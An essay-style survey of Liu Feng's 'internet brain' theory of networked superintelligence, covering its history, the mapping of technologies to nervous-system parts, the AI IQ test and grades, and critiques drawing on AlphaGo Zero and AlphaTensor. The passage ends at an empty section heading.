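# Liu Feng's The Rise of Superintelligence (崛起的超级智能) and the internet brain

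## The book, its author and its reception

*The Rise of Superintelligence* (崛起的超级智能) is a 2019 book by the Chinese researcher Liu Feng (刘锋). In it Liu argues that a global superintelligence is emerging from the people and machines that the internet connects. He calls this system the "internet brain" because he thinks the internet, with everything linked to it, is developing a structure like that of a human brain. Liu's superintelligence is the whole network, including its people, whereas most discussion of superintelligence concerns an AI system that a laboratory might build.

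The book came late in a long project. Liu first published his comparison of the internet with the brain in 2008 and spent the next decade extending it in papers, an earlier book and essays for general readers.

### Two meanings of "superintelligence"

The word "superintelligence" owes much of its current use to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Brundage's review, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), describes the book as a study of the future of AI and related technologies and of the risks they may pose to civilization. Bostrom uses the word to mean an intellect far beyond the best human minds in almost every field. This definition sets a standard of performance, so applying it would mean comparing a system with the most capable people in each field and checking whether it is far ahead in nearly all of them.

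In Liu's sense, superintelligence is the combined intelligence of networked people, machines and the cloud (the remote data centers that store and process other people's data). The most compact statement of this idea is in an essay from 2019, which survives in condensed form as 21CTO's *Can the Internet Brain Spark a New Superintelligence?*, on a site for software developers. 21CTO does not name the essay's author, though the essay rests on the internet brain model and its argument closely tracks Liu's. It contains a formula:

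ΩSI = HI + MI + CI

HI stands for human collective intelligence, MI for machine intelligence and CI for cloud intelligence. The omega refers to the Omega point, the final state of evolution in the writings of the French priest and paleontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. (21CTO credits the name to a philosopher called "De Rijk", evidently a garbling of Teilhard's Chinese name, so the exact wording of the summary deserves some caution.)

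The formula doesn't work well as arithmetic. None of its three quantities has a unit, and two of them overlap, since much of a networked device's processing happens in the cloud. It works better as a list of ingredients, but a network of people and machines could contain all of them and still fall well short of what Bostrom means by superintelligence. This difference in meaning helps to explain how the essay could date the arrival of superintelligence to 2019, when no AI system was anywhere near Bostrom's threshold. According to 21CTO, the new superintelligence is supposed to surpass natural swarms, which is a much lower bar than surpassing the best human minds at almost everything.

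The two senses can still apply to the same object. Bostrom's definition does not require a single machine, and he allows that a large, well-organized collective might qualify. But the collective would have to perform at that level, and its size and connections alone would not be enough.

### Ants, encyclopedias and global brains

The idea that a group might have a mind of its own is much older than the internet. In 1911 the American entomologist William Morton Wheeler described an ant colony as a single organism. No ant directs the colony, yet the colony feeds itself, defends its nest and divides its labor. This is usually called collective intelligence, the ability of a group to solve problems that its members could not solve alone. 21CTO also gives a looser definition from George Pór, which it dates to 1991. Pór defines collective intelligence as a capacity to evolve toward greater complexity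 through differentiation and integration, competition and cooperation. The internet easily meets this definition because it has plainly grown more complex. The definition does not settle the harder question of whether the internet solves problems better as it grows.

Ant colonies are also an imperfect precedent for an internet brain. The workers in a colony are usually close relatives, and natural selection has acted on whole colonies for roughly a hundred million years. Nothing comparable has shaped the internet's users, who often want opposite things. So although Wheeler's colony is good evidence that simple members can form a capable whole, it is rather weak evidence that any large, well-connected crowd will do so.

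Writers were applying the idea to human knowledge long before Liu. In essays of the late 1930s, H. G. Wells proposed a "World Brain", a permanent world encyclopedia open to everyone. Wells's brain would mostly store knowledge, but later authors wanted one that could think. The Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen modeled the internet as a "global brain", a single information-processing system that includes both its users and their machines. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel treated building such a brain as an engineering project in *Creating Internet Intelligence*, a book from the start of the 2000s with "the Emerging Global Brain" in its subtitle. He moved from the philosophy of mind to the protocols software agents would use to communicate, with the aim of turning existing networks into a worldwide digital mind.

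Others thought the global mind had already arrived. In *Search and Emergence*, the mathematician and novelist Rucker (2010) wrote that people used to imagine it as a very smart person and assumed it would need a huge breakthrough in AI. He thought search engines, user-edited encyclopedias and clever apps had supplied it without one. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly was more interested in method. In *Toward a Global Brain*, a chapter of his book *WTF?*, he advises readers, as Liu might have, to find the seeds of the future in the present, study them, and ask how things will look when they are normal.

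The nearest parallel in date is Thomas Malone's *Superminds*, published a year before Liu's book. Malone, the founding director of the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence, argues that groups of people can be far smarter than any individual, and that computers can make them smarter still. His superminds are familiar institutions such as hierarchies, markets and democracies, and there are many of them that can be studied separately. Liu describes a single global system, which makes his claim bolder and much harder to test, since there is no second internet to compare it with.

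By 2008, others had already claimed that the internet resembles a brain. Liu differed in assigning particular technologies to particular parts of a nervous system and using the parts still missing to predict what would come next.

### From the 2008 paper to the 2019 book

The starting point was a paper of September 23, 2008, which Liu wrote with Peng Geng and Liu Ying of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and published on the website China Science Paper Online. Later references give different titles for what appears to be the same paper. Liu's essay *智慧社会的产生、建设与未来* ("The origin, construction and future of the smart society"), from about 2018, gives the title in Chinese as 互联网进化的趋势与规律, roughly "Trends and laws of internet evolution". Liu's English papers use "Discovery and Analysis of Internet Evolution Law" and, in *Analysis of the Relation between Artificial Intelligence and the Internet* (2018),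 "Findings and Analysis on the Law of the Internet Evolution".

In *Definition and Research of Internet Neurology* (2015), Liu recounted the 2008 argument, which ran in two directions. First, anatomists already know a good deal about the structure of the brain, so that knowledge can be used to predict the next stage of the internet. Liu called this prediction rather than planning, since in his view engineers have been building a brain without meaning to. Second, the internet evolves so fast that watching it can provide clues to the brain. The three authors even asserted that the human brain should contain an address coding system and a search engine. Liu repeated the idea in *City Brain, a New Architecture of Smart City* (2017), which quotes the 2008 paper as saying that the human brain has had all the internet's functions for at least tens of thousands of years.

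Few later readers seem to have taken up the second half of Liu's argument, from the internet to the brain, but he worked on it a good deal at first. In March 2010 he ran a classroom experiment at the Academy's university to look for a search-engine function in the human brain. The same year, the journal *Complex Systems and Complexity Science* published his longer comparison of the two systems. Liu thought a lot was at stake. In a blog post with the abstract of *互联网与神经学的交叉对比研究* ("A cross-comparison of the internet and neurology"), he wrote that Americans would not fully notice the subject from a scientific angle until after 2011 at the earliest, and that by then they would be at least four years behind.

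Goertzel's book contradicts that boast, at least for the general analogy. Liu's narrower claim, to have compared the internet and neurology systematically and in both directions, is more defensible. In 2015 Liu cited two foreign studies as signs that others were catching up. One was *Network Cosmology* (2012), by the physicist Dmitri Krioukov and colleagues, which Liu took to show that the internet and the brain's networks are highly similar in how they develop and are built. The paper is mainly about the causal structure of spacetime, and the likeness it reports is a statistical one that many large networks share. The other was a 2015 study from the University of Basel. Liu described it as showing that each neuron in the human brain has many links but strong ones only to the few cells most like it, much as in a social network, but the experiments were on mice. Neither study tested Liu's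 model, and similar patterns of connections don't show that two networks function alike.

Tsinghua University Press published Liu's first book, *Internet Evolution Theory* (互联网进化论), in September 2012. He describes it as covering the internet's nervous systems one by one, discussing how a reflex might run through the network, and reporting the classroom experiment. In it he also conjectures that neurons exchange short messages and "follow" one another as microblog users do. Liu conceded that nobody had proved this and left it to neuroscientists to design the experiments.

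Liu's work also changed direction in 2012, according to Liu and Shi (2018) in *Research on Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, when he and Yong Shi began to ask whether they could measure the intelligence of the evolving internet brain. Shi directs the Academy's Research Center on Fictitious Economy and Data Science. (The center uses "fictitious economy" to translate a Chinese term for finance and related activity, as distinct from the production of goods.) Measuring the internet required a scale that would also fit people, robots and computer programs, so their question widened to AI in general. The two men developed a common description of all intelligent systems and, in 2014, an IQ test for both people and machines. Liu completed his doctoral thesis, on testing search engines by this method, at Beijing Jiaotong University in 2015.

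The author notes in Liu, Shi and Liu (2017), *Intelligence Quotient and Intelligence Grade of Artificial Intelligence*, indicate the group's expertise. Liu has a doctorate in computing, and his stated research interests include the relationship between the internet, AI and brain science. Shi works on data mining, business intelligence and decision-making, has published more than 300 papers, and holds a second chair at the University of Nebraska at Omaha. Liu Ying works on e-commerce and the internet economy. None of the three notes mentions any training in neuroscience. That does not make the model wrong, but these computer and management researchers borrowed its brain from another field, and they have to show that the likeness goes deeper than a diagram. One of the early papers on the IQ test appeared in the *International Journal of Information Technology and Decision Making*, of which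 Shi is editor-in-chief, so its publication there is weaker evidence of outside scrutiny than publication elsewhere would have been.

Over these years the name of the central idea changed from "internet virtual brain" to "internet brain". The early papers address neurologists as much as engineers, but by 2017 and 2018 Liu was writing about cities, industry and government. His smart-society essay starts from the Chinese Communist Party's congress of October 2017, where the phrase "smart society" (智慧社会) entered official policy. The essay describes where cloud computing, the Internet of Things (everyday objects with sensors and network connections), big data and AI fit in the internet brain. It also describes two centers of intelligence in such a society, one made of AI and cloud computing and the other of human groups on social networks. How these two form and relate to each other is the first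 of six problems Liu lists for further research. The thesis of the 2019 book depends on this problem, because any account of a superintelligence made of people and machines needs to explain how the two combine.

### Reception

Signed, independent reviews of *The Rise of Superintelligence* are hard to find in Chinese or English, and their scarcity does not indicate how readers received the book.

The ideas behind the book circulated through republished essays. A committee on innovation in information technology republished Liu's smart-society essay on its account on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, and 21CTO republished the 2019 essay for software developers. Neither added an assessment of the argument. In the smart-society essay, Liu writes that his research group has produced more than twenty related papers and one book. According to the 2017 author note, Liu himself has five papers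 in the major international citation indexes. These figures count publications and don't show how many other researchers have used the work.

Liu also points to signs that practice was moving in his direction. In January 2018 Shanghai published a three-year plan for urban management that called for better "nerve endings", a system of "neurons" and a "city brain", which is also Liu's term for his model applied to running a city. The same month, the ride-hailing company Didi launched a "traffic brain". This vocabulary is strikingly close to Liu's, but Shanghai's officials could have picked it up from any of several Chinese technology companies. Such companies had been selling products with similar names for years, including Baidu Brain and iFlytek's Superbrain, and Alibaba had been promoting a City Brain in Hangzhou since 2016. The plan is decent evidence that the metaphor had become popular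 in China by the time Liu's book appeared, but there is very little in it to show whether Liu popularized it.

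## How the internet is said to work as a brain

Since 1969, engineers and companies have added to the internet for their own separate reasons, without a master plan. Liu's model starts from the idea that this work has produced the parts of a nervous system: cameras and sensors that serve as something like senses, data centers that process what they pick up, and connected machines that let the network act. He thinks these parts appeared because the internet is evolving towards the structure of a brain.

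Some neuroscientists have seen a resemblance too. About two years before Liu's 2008 paper, Terry Sejnowski wrote in *The net is evolving a structure not unlike the human brain* that the internet's growth looked more like biological evolution than engineering. Most engineered systems fail when pushed past their design limits, but the internet kept working at a size its inventors had not imagined because it continually reroutes its packets of data. Sejnowski also noted that two neurons in the cerebral cortex have less than a one-in-a-million chance of being directly connected. The cortex therefore sends much of its traffic through hubs, as the internet does.

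In a 2012 conference paper, Liu and Yue Zhang of California State University, Northridge, offered a reason to expect the internet to resemble a brain. They argued that people have always extended their bodies with tools: a stick extends the arm, a telescope extends the eye, and an abacus or a computer extends the brain. On this view, the internet's real function is to connect human brains, and computers are only the means, so its structure should resemble that of a brain. That last step doesn't follow, since roads connect cities without resembling them. To establish the likeness, Liu has to show it part by part, and most of his work on the model tries to do so.

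### The parts and their dates

In *Research on Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2018), Liu and Shi define the internet brain as a giant brain-like system that forms as the internet evolves to closely resemble the human brain. It has sight, hearing, bodily sensation, movement and memory, as well as central and autonomic nervous systems. A network of "neurons" connects people, AI systems, tools, rivers, mountains and animals. The system uses this network to recognize what is happening, make decisions and act on the world.

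Liu's smart-society essay matches each part to a technology and, in most cases, to a date.

| Technology | Part of the nervous system | Liu's date |
|---|---|---|
| Blogs, Web 2.0 and social networks | Network of neurons | 2004 |
| Internet of Things | Sensory nerves | 2008 |
| Cloud computing | Central nervous system | 2009 |
| Mobile internet, optical fiber and 3G | Nerve fibers | 2010 |
| Industrial internet and robots | Motor nerves | 2012 |
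| Big data | Material for memory and judgment | 2013 |
| AI | What activates the other parts and links them | 2015 |
| Edge computing | Nerve endings | None given |

The dates are approximate and mark waves of investment and attention. Elsewhere in the same essay, Liu puts the start of social networks at about 2000, the Internet of Things at 2009 and cloud computing at 2010.

The sensory nerves are devices that register heat, light, gas, pressure, sound and much else. In one of Liu's early examples, Chinese authorities began placing sensors in soil, rivers and air in 2006. The sensors sent readings to a processing center to help with decisions about floods and droughts. He counts webcams and Google's Street View as the beginnings of sight. All these data travel along the nerve fibers to the cloud, where software processes them and issues instructions. The motor nerves carry out the instructions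 through robots, drones, 3D printers and self-driving vehicles. Liu traces the motor nerves to the 1980s, when people first controlled printers and copiers over a network.

Edge computing moves some processing out of the data center and into the camera, car or machine, which is why Liu compares it to nerve endings that have become cleverer and sturdier. Big data is the data that the other parts have transmitted and accumulated. AI has no single location. In *City Brain, a New Architecture of Smart City*, Liu calls it the "catalyst and soul" of the system, since it can analyze data in the cloud, recognize objects in a camera or act as an assistant on a phone.

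### Big SNS

Liu thinks two structures matter more than any of these technologies. The first, which he calls "Big SNS" (short for "social networking service"), is a social network in which every building, car, shop, street lamp, appliance and program has an account, as well as every person. Each account acts as a neuron, and things use theirs to post their current state and exchange messages with people and other things.

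Liu writes that many smart-city projects have produced "information islands", systems that one department uses and no other can read. The idea is meant to connect such systems. If a traffic light, an ambulance and a hospital all had accounts on the same network, the ambulance could send the light a signal that it was coming and send the hospital its arrival time. They would need a common way to exchange messages, but nobody would have to build a separate link for each pair.

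The accounts are very uneven as neurons, though. One belongs to a street lamp that can report only whether it is on, and another to a person with a whole brain. Brains also learn partly by strengthening and weakening the connections between neurons. Liu describes how the parts of Big SNS might communicate, but he gives no comparable rule for changing their connections and doesn't explain how the network would get better at anything.

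### The cloud reflex arc

The other structure is the cloud reflex arc. In a bodily reflex like the knee jerk, a receptor detects a stimulus, a nerve carries the signal to a center, and another nerve carries a command to an effector, such as a muscle. In Liu's version, networked sensors are the receptors, communication lines are the nerves, the cloud with its data and AI is the center, and connected devices are the effectors. People can also act as receptors by noticing a problem, or as effectors by dealing with one.

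An arc can therefore start from a sensor, a person or a program and end in a device, a person or a program, which gives nine kinds. Liu uses a fire in a building to illustrate the six kinds that start from a sensor or a person, and a full data store to illustrate the three that start from a program.

| Start | Ends in a device | Ends in a person | Ends in a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Heat and gas sensors set off a firefighting robot | The sensors' alarm brings the fire brigade | A program assesses the sensors' alarm |
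| Person | A watchman's alarm button sets off the robot | The watchman's alarm brings the fire brigade | A program assesses the watchman's alarm |
| Program | A monitoring program switches on spare storage | The program messages the staff on duty | The program gets another program to stop writing data |

In the arc from sensor to device, for example, a temperature sensor detects that a room is too hot and a gas sensor detects rising carbon dioxide. They send an alarm to a server, which orders the building's robot to turn a water gun on the fire. In the arc from sensor to person, the server instead alerts the nearest fire brigade, which sends a crew. If a watchman sees smoke before the sensors react, he can press a button to bring either the robot or the fire brigade.

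In the arcs that end in a program, the program only judges how dangerous the situation is and whether to report it. A second arc has to run from the program to the robot or the brigade to get the fire put out, so a real emergency would usually need a chain of arcs. Liu's nine arcs are best read as building blocks. They are useful because a planner who uses them has to ask who or what notices a problem, who decides and who acts.

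Liu also asks how the system should choose among possible paths. An arc has one path through the network and another through the physical world, and the fastest message does little good if it reaches a fire station on the wrong side of a river. In his essay, Liu treats this as a problem for graph theory, the mathematics of networks, and leaves it for future research.

### A brain for a city

Liu's 2017 paper applies the model to the smart city, an idea that had spread since IBM's chief executive gave a speech on a "smarter planet" in November 2008. Liu thought many of the resulting projects lacked an overall design. His "city brain" is a subset of the internet brain and has the same parts. It extends beyond the city's borders, because one city's data may be stored on servers in another.

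The paper also proposes a "City IQ", a score for how far a city has developed its brain. Liu bases the score on two things, and leaves out the city's size and the amount of technology it owns because cities differ so much in area and population.

- **The neural network.** Four measures cover how reliably the network runs, how well its separate systems form one whole, what share of residents, businesses, agencies and equipment it connects, and how actively they exchange information.
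- **The reflex arcs.** The 2017 version lists twelve services, among them security, traffic, energy, education, medical care and environmental protection. For each service the scale records how quickly the arc responds and how stable it is.

This is a sensible improvement on counting cameras and servers, because a small town whose systems work together could rate higher than a large city full of incompatible equipment. But the scale has no weights for combining its measures into a single score, and the paper doesn't score any city. Size can also still affect the result, because Liu would judge unity partly by the number of separate systems a city runs, and a big city is likely to run more.

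More seriously, the scale doesn't record whether a response was right. A city that quickly and reliably sent fire engines to the wrong address would score well on both measures of its reflex arcs. City IQ measures connection and speed, which are useful to know about a city but are much less than people usually mean by intelligence.

### Does the comparison explain anything?

The obvious objection to Liu's model is that it only relabels what networked computing already explains. Without the anatomical words, his city brain is a control system with sensors, a processor, machines that act, and lines connecting them. A heating system with a thermostat has all of these. An engineer who knew no neurology would expect networks to gain sensors and machines as these became cheaper, and would describe City IQ as a measure of how well systems work together and how fast they respond.

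Some of Liu's own writing supports the objection. *Analysis of the Relation between Artificial Intelligence and the Internet*, which he co-wrote, says cloud computing arose because most internet companies were struggling to pay for their own hardware and software, while giants such as Google, IBM and Amazon had spare capacity to share. This is a good explanation, and it doesn't depend on any comparison with a central nervous system.

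Liu's best defense is that his 2008 paper forecast that the internet would have senses, motor nerves, a memory and a central nervous system, and most of the waves in his table came afterwards. He deserves some credit, but he was extending trends that had already begun. The International Telecommunication Union had published a report on the Internet of Things in 2005, and Google and IBM had announced a cloud computing partnership in October 2007.

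To improve on an engineer's extrapolation, the model would have to predict something that brains have, the internet lacked, and engineers had no other reason to expect. The autonomic nervous system, which controls the heartbeat and digestion without conscious effort, seemed promising. It was still among the main parts in Liu and Shi's *Structure and Operation Mechanism of Internet Virtual Brain* (2014), but neither the smart-society essay nor the city brain paper assigns any technology to it. Big SNS is a better candidate. A plain account of computing gives no particular reason to expect street lamps to join a social network, so the prediction that they will could fail. In 2017 Liu still listed how to build Big SNS as work to be done.

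Another problem is that the same technology can be matched to different parts of the body. In the smart-society essay, AI activates the whole system, but in the 2019 essay that 21CTO condensed, it corresponds to the reflex arcs. The city brain paper defines the Internet of Things as the sensory system, then adds the motor system a few paragraphs later. Edge computing could just as easily be the spinal cord, because a camera with its own chip can react without the cloud, much as the knee jerk runs through the spinal cord without the brain.

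The Principia Cybernetica project's *From World-Wide Web to Super-Brain* (1995) maps the same network onto the brain quite differently. Its web pages are concepts and its hyperlinks are the associations between them. A search would spread from page to page along the links, so a question about pets could also reach documents about animals. Links that many users followed would grow stronger and neglected ones would weaken, as connections in the brain do. This version includes the learning rule that Big SNS lacks, but it has no sensory or motor nerves, so it could not detect and put out a fire. Both mappings are reasonable, and it is hard to think of an observation that would favor one over the other, which suggests that the fit between the internet and the brain depends a good deal on the choices of the person doing the mapping.

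Even a perfect match of functions would not show that the internet is evolving towards the brain's structure. Bats and insects both fly, but their wings are built very differently. Live Science's *Study: Your Brain Works Like the Internet* describes research in which a few regions of the brain had many connections and most had only a few, as on the internet. But social and biochemical networks follow the same principle, so the evidence about structure has the same limit as *Network Cosmology*.

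A claim about evolution also needs measurements over time. Researchers could choose some features of the brain's network, measure them on the internet every few years, and see whether the two were becoming more alike. Liu and Zhang's 2012 paper has drawings of the internet at successive stages but no such measurements. In 2015 Liu was more cautious. He set sixteen research questions for "internet neurology", his name for the joint study of the internet and the brain, and the first was whether the internet is evolving towards the brain's functions and structure. His 2018 definition of the internet brain assumed that it is.

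In their paper on AI and the internet, Liu and his co-authors proposed building a miniature internet inside a large computer, with its own social network, encyclopedia and search engine, and connecting it to a laboratory's sensors. They would then apply machine learning to the data it produced and watch for signs of intelligence. The proposal does not include a comparison with the same computer, data and algorithms without the brain-like arrangement. With that comparison, the experiment could test whether the arrangement lets the system solve problems it otherwise could not.

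### Search engines in the head

Liu also made the bolder converse claim: he expected scientists to find counterparts of a search engine, an address system, Facebook and Cisco's routers in the human brain. His 2010 paper described experiments to look for several of these. He tried one in a classroom, but his 2015 account of it gives neither the method nor the results, so it is weak evidence.

*Google and the Mind* provides better evidence, though it was not a test of Liu's model. It asked people for the first word that came to mind beginning with a given letter, then tried to predict their answers with PageRank, the part of Google's search engine that ranks a page highly when other highly ranked pages link to it. Instead of web pages, it used a network of words linked by people's associations. PageRank predicted the answers better than a word's frequency did, and better than the number of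 words that bring it to mind. Memory and search engines both have to find the right item among a great many, and they may do so in similar ways. This is about the closest the evidence comes to supporting Liu's idea of a search engine in the brain, but the study concerns how people retrieve words and does not locate a separate mechanism for it.

The psychologist Dan Graham has argued that neuroscientists neglected how the brain routes messages because they thought of it as a computer. Hobart and William Smith Colleges' *The Brain as Internet* (2014) reports his view that the internet is a better comparison, which he proposed as a direction for research. The Salk Institute's *The Internet and your brain are more alike than you think* (2017) reports a more concrete finding, that a similar rule governs the flow of traffic in both systems. PsyPost's *Network model for tracking Twitter memes sheds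 light on information spreading* (2015) describes how researchers used techniques for following information through social networks to trace how it spreads through the brain.

Liu was right that the internet could give neuroscientists useful ideas, though his hunches about search and routing look better than the one about addresses. An internet address identifies a destination regardless of what the message contains. Human memory seems to work largely by content, so a few notes can bring back a whole song, and none of these studies found anything like a numbered address in the brain. Neuroscience has also given computer scientists ideas. The Salk Institute's *Fruit fly brains inform search engines of the future* (2017) reports that the way flies recognize similar smells suggested a new approach to search algorithms.

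### Would it be conscious?

Liu said at a public discussion in 2018 that connecting lines and nodes is not enough to produce consciousness. He was replying to an audience member who suggested that the internet might be complex enough to be aware of itself, if every device is a neuron and every connection a nerve. Liu said scientists in Europe had already connected large numbers of simulated neurons without producing consciousness. He added that basic questions about how consciousness arises in the brain were still unsolved, so there was no scientific path to building it.

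His conclusion is sensible, but the European example is weaker than he made it sound, because there is no agreed test for detecting consciousness in a simulation. Sejnowski had raised the same difficulty about the internet. He wrote that we don't know whether some other animals are conscious in the way we are, so it is unclear how we would find out whether a network is conscious.

Liu said that intelligence, like consciousness, does not arise merely from linking nodes together. If so, a brain-like layout cannot by itself make the internet intelligent, and any intelligence his internet brain has must depend on the people and programs it connects.

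## Why Liu places superintelligence in the network and not in a machine

Liu thinks the machines on the internet can supply only part of the intelligence a superintelligence needs. In their 2018 paper on ethics, Liu and Shi argue that AI shares some of the functions of human knowledge but cannot replace people in creativity or in judging the value of what someone creates. They write that AI also cannot set the direction and goals of its own evolution, because people drive that evolution. They conclude that AI is still one of humanity's tools.

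If they are right, a machine working alone will always lack essential abilities that people have. The internet already connects billions of people to machines that calculate faster and store more than they can, so Liu looks for superintelligence in the network.

Liu also argues from history. *Analysis of the Relation between Artificial Intelligence and the Internet*, which he co-wrote, traces the AI boom to the combination of Geoffrey Hinton's 2006 deep learning method, which could process enormous amounts of data, and the internet, which had the data. The paper therefore counts AI among the internet's products. This claim has held up well, since later large language models learned mostly from text that people had put online. But a system can stop depending on what produced it, so the history doesn't show that AI will always depend on people.

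### Right brain and left brain

The formula ΩSI = HI + MI + CI expresses this argument. According to 21CTO, human wisdom (HI) forms the "right brain" of the superintelligence, and machine and cloud intelligence (MI and CI) form its "left brain". These halves match the two centers of intelligence in Liu's smart-society essay. He compared the two at the 2018 discussion, saying that AI systems on the internet had reached the level of a child of five or six, whereas a social network given a test question would score beyond the top of the scale.

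Crowds on the internet have a mixed record. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, won a game against more than 50,000 people, who voted online on each move with advice from several young experts. Ten years later a few dozen mathematicians, commenting on Timothy Gowers's blog, found a new proof of a difficult theorem in about six weeks. The size of each crowd probably mattered less than how its members could contribute. The mathematicians could build on one another's ideas and discard the bad ones, while most of Kasparov's opponents could do little except vote.

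The picture of two hemispheres doesn't help much. In a real brain, creative work uses both hemispheres, and roughly 200 million nerve fibers connect them. 21CTO describes no equivalent connection. It lists eight corporate "brains", from Google Brain to Huawei's EI, as preparation for a great convergence in 2019, but doesn't explain why rival companies would join theirs.

### One scale for people and machines

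Liu's low opinion of machine creativity rests partly on tests. He and Shi based them on their common description of people and machines, the standard intelligence model. It starts from the von Neumann architecture, the 1940s design behind most computers, which has a calculating unit, a control unit, a memory, an input and an output. They added a generator of new ideas and an outside store of knowledge that different systems can share. In this model, any intelligent system takes in knowledge, masters it, creates more and gives it out. Its score is a weighted sum:

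Q = a·f(I) + b·f(O) + c·f(S) + d·f(C), where a + b + c + d = 100%

I stands for taking knowledge in, O for giving it out, S for mastering and storing it, and C for creating it. Each f is the score for one ability, and a, b, c and d are the weights. *A Study on Artificial Intelligence IQ and Standard Intelligent Model* (Liu and Shi, 2015) sets the weights by the Delphi method, in which experts usually revise their estimates over several rounds. Creation received 65%, mastery 15%, and input and output 10% each.

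The test splits the four abilities into 15 sub-tests. For each sub-test, the examiners drew four questions from a bank of 40 and gave 25 points for each correct answer. A system scored nothing if it could not receive the question or took more than three minutes to reply, and a search engine got credit only if its top result contained the answer. In the sample questions, the system has to name the world's longest river, draw a rectangle, and write a story of under 200 words with "student" and "dream" among its keywords.

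In 2014 Liu and Shi tested 50 search engines and people aged six, twelve and eighteen. Liu and colleagues began a new round of machine tests in February 2016 and compared the results with the 2014 human scores.

| | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Age eighteen | 97 | – |
| Age twelve | 84.5 | – |
| Age six | 55.5 | – |
| Google | 26.5 | 47.28 |
| Baidu | 23.5 | 32.92 |
| Sogou | 22 | 32.25 |
| Bing | 13.5 | 31.98 |
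| Siri | – | 23.94 |

Google improved a lot in two years and still trailed the six-year-old. The weights explain much of that gap. A machine with full marks for everything except creation would score 35, about twenty points below the child. In 2014 the search engines matched or passed the people in general knowledge, calculation and translation, but they scored almost nothing for creation.

The human scores are unreliable. In 2015 Liu and Shi described "three human subjects", though later papers call them groups, so the score of 97 may come from a single eighteen-year-old. The maximum was 100, so the social network that Liu expected to go off the scale could have scored at most three points higher. The test therefore could not have detected a superintelligence of any kind.

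The questions about creation are a bigger problem. In the mathematical version of their model, Liu and Shi count something as innovation only if it is real knowledge that the system did not already have and that intelligent systems do not already share. Most people rarely meet this standard. Yet *Three IQs of AI Systems and their Testing Methods* (Liu, Shi and Liu, 2017) presents a revised test whose creation questions include what number follows 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and 16, and which animal resembles a wolf but is tame and loyal. These questions test reasoning, and a system could answer them all correctly without creating anything new. Leading AI systems now answer such questions easily, so the old scores are useful only as a record of what search engines and phone assistants could do at the time.

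### The seven grades and AlphaGo

Liu and his colleagues also sorted systems into seven grades, based on whether they can communicate with people and gain, share and create knowledge.

| Grade | What the system can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Take in information or give it out, but not both | None |
| 1 | Exchange no information with people | Stones, sticks, drops of water |
| 2 | Exchange information, with a fixed store of knowledge | Robot vacuum cleaners, older washing machines |
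| 3 | Add to its knowledge, but not over a network | Home computers, phones, AlphaGo |
| 4 | Share knowledge over a network | Google Brain, cloud robots, ordinary websites |
| 5 | Create, recognize the value of what it creates, and apply it | Human beings |
| 6 | Do all of this without limit | God |

AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. Liu and colleagues placed it in at least grade two because it could play and store data, and raised it to grade three because its makers kept upgrading it. It ran on many processors across a network, but they kept it out of grade four because Google had not let it accept challenges online. They argued that it was not creative, because people had set its rules and supplied its training. They pointed out that a program that multiplied pairs of random numbers 361 times would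 also produce a sequence nobody had seen before, by a purely mechanical process.

This comparison overlooks that AlphaGo selected moves that were likely to win, which professional players went on to study, while the multiplying program has no basis for selecting one sequence over another. The point about online play was also out of date by the time the paper appeared in 2017. Around New Year, a newer version of AlphaGo had played 60 online games against leading professionals without losing any.

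The rule about sharing knowledge has odd results. An ordinary website reaches grade four because it exchanges information with other systems, so it outranks a program that had just beaten one of the best Go players in the world. Phones are in grade three, supposedly because they cannot update over a network, though they had been doing so for years. Connection can make a system more useful, but ranking it above skill is strange. The ranking fits a theory that places intelligence in the network.

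The grades also conflict with the test scores. Grades two to four require a creation score of zero. If the 2016 test kept the published weights, Google's score of 47.28 must have included at least 12.28 points for creation, because everything else is worth at most 35 points. By the mathematical condition alone, Google would then belong in grade five with humans.

An earlier version of the classification is harder to reconcile with Liu's thesis. In 2015 he and Shi placed "the whole Internet system" among systems that can store new knowledge but not create it, along with upgradable computers and simpler animals. Liu can rank his superintelligence above that class only because he counts the internet's users as part of it, and the same reasoning would make a library creative by counting its readers.

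### Could a machine do it alone?

Liu and his colleagues wrote that AlphaGo would be a better candidate for innovation if, without human help, it could obtain its own data, program itself and improve by playing simulated games. In October 2017, within weeks of their paper, DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which was given the rules of Go, started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. After three days, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

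AlphaGo Zero met most of the description. It generated its own data and became far stronger than a predecessor that had learned from human experts. People still wrote its learning algorithm and chose the game, and DeepMind had also improved the program's design, so the absence of human games does not explain all of its progress. But in Go, at least, a machine could do without the human contribution that Liu thought essential.

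Liu's main rivals think this could happen far beyond board games. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in 1965: designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design a better machine, which could then design one better still. Software can also run much faster than a brain, and a company can make thousands of copies that share whatever one of them learns. Such a system might lose time whenever it had to wait for a human idea. In that case, the people who form the right hemisphere of Liu's internet brain would slow down the machines that form the left.

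Good's argument has a gap because it starts from a machine that is already better than people at everything, including deciding what is worth doing, which is where Liu and Shi expect machines to fail. In 2017 Liu's group left open whether AI would overtake human intelligence or only approach it. They drew a curve for each possibility and proposed repeating their tests to find out which was right. By 2018 Liu and Shi were much firmer about what AI cannot do, but they reported no new scores to support the change.

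Under the strict definition of innovation that Liu and Shi gave in 2015, a machine was creating new knowledge by 2022. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, by Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues (2022), describes AlphaTensor, a DeepMind program descended from AlphaGo Zero. It treated the search for a way to multiply two matrices (grids of numbers) as a game in which the program lost a point for every multiplication. For four-by-four matrices, in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, it found a method that takes 47 multiplications. The best known method, which dated from 1969, took 49. Nobody had the new method before, so it meets Liu and Shi's definition.

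Grade five also requires a system to recognize the value of what it creates, and here AlphaTensor is less of a challenge to Liu's view. Its developers chose the problem and built the measure of success into the game. The program never had to work out why faster multiplication would be useful, or whether another problem deserved the effort more.

In this case people judged what was valuable, as Liu and Shi would expect. But nobody had asked AlphaTensor to do this, so its success does not support their stronger claim that AI cannot replace people in judging value.

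### Yang's objection to the ladder

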